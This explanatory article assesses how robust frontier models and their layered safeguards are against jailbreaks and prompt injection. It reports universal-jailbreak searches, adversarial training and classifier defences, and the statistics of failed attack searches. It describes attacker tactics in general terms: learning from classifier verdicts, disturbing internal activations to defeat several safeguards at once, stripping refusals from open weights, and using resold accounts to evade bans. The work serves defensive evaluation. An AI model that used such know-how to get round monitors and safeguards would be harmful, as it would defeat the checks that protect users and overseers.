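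According to the same system card, OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6 mainly against prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0% of one set of prompt injections, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4. Its resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise in the same way, which suggests that this adversarial training helped mostly against the attacks it targeted.

In another test of the outer safeguards, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

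| Condition | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model was almost as capable as usual. The safeguards reduced its success rate to 10%, and fixes aimed at this attack reduced it to zero. OpenAI already knew about the attack when the zero was measured, so that result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a new one.

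Anthropic's models show a similar gap between model and system. A model's own refusals can get slightly worse without making the finished product easy to jailbreak. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an online review, explains that the two products share one model and that Fable adds classifiers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had, but it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

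Monitoring and account bans limit how often an attacker can try. If an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the developer bans an account after 50, an attacker needs about 200 accounts to make 10,000 attempts. This makes the whole attack more expensive, though the model is no harder to fool on any one attempt. Gleave thinks bans are currently weak because resellers make new accounts easy to get, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit from each customer.

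Gleave is nevertheless more optimistic than before about the combined defences. Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and believed for most of that time that attackers had the advantage, but told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now seem to have it when an attacker wants detailed help over many steps. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating through thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. Gleave adds that even jailbroken models tend to reveal the harmful plan in their reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. This argument for monitoring the model would hold even if refusal training had reached a ceiling.

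The layers help less if they share a weakness. Some newer classifiers read the model's internal activations, which takes little extra compute. Gleave warns that an attack that disturbs those activations could defeat several safeguards at once, as in the example where 50 attempts succeed instead of 5.

When a model's weights are public, anyone can test it without classifiers or bans. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break such a model. But attackers can also change the weights, and AISI notes that simple techniques remove trained refusals with few resources. Quickly breaking a model that way shows how easily someone can undo refusal training, but not how well the training resists prompts. To measure resistance to prompts, researchers would need to give the same expert attackers the same time on one commercial model with its classifiers on and off.

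### What a failed search can prove

A tester who sees 300 independent attempts fail can say, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. More generally,

highest success rate still plausible ≈ 3 / number of failed attempts

FAR.AI's random search comes close to meeting this rule's conditions, because the researchers drew attacks at random from a fixed collection. They found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 attacks, which implies that at most about 0.3% of the collection would be universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the collection contains more than 100 million attacks, so the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

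The rule doesn't apply to the 500 expert-guided attacks, since the expert didn't choose them at random, so their failure can't be turned into a percentage. The failure is still informative because the same selection worked so well against the other two models.

Near-copies of an attack add little evidence. If a tester rewords each of ten techniques 30 times, every attempt fails, and the rewording makes no difference, the 300 failures count as only ten. Up to 26% of new techniques could still plausibly succeed.

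The rule is even less reliable against an attacker who adapts, because each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, so 300 random guesses will almost certainly fail. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, someone who listens can set the dials one at a time and open the lock in at most 40 tries. In the worst case, the first 39 tries fail and the 40th is certain to work, though its chance of success according to the rule is below 8%.

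OpenAI showed AISI's testers the classifier verdicts, which gave them feedback on their attacks. An ordinary attacker gets less feedback, but can still learn from which requests the system blocks. This difference helps explain why GPT-5.6 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks while AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round. FAR.AI's test also came later, after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported.

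The thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5 are better evidence than thousands of random prompts, because skilled people were adapting their attacks throughout. The rule would apply to hours only if testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, and the rate isn't constant. It may fall once testers have used up their best ideas, or jump when someone invents a new kind of attack. Even if it were constant, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would be consistent with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand people working for ten hours each would find about ten. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

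The developer also changes the system during testing. An attack that failed in June may have been blocked by a classifier that the company loosened in August to reduce false alarms, and one that succeeded may have exploited a gap that the company has since closed. Long-running tests therefore combine attempts on several systems.

A model with no published jailbreak may still have been jailbroken. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Gleave et al.) describes confidentiality agreements that stop testers from publishing and usage policies that forbid the testing itself. Companies also have an incentive to play down what researchers report to them. A criminal who found a universal jailbreak would have even less reason than a researcher to announce it, since the developer would then fix it.
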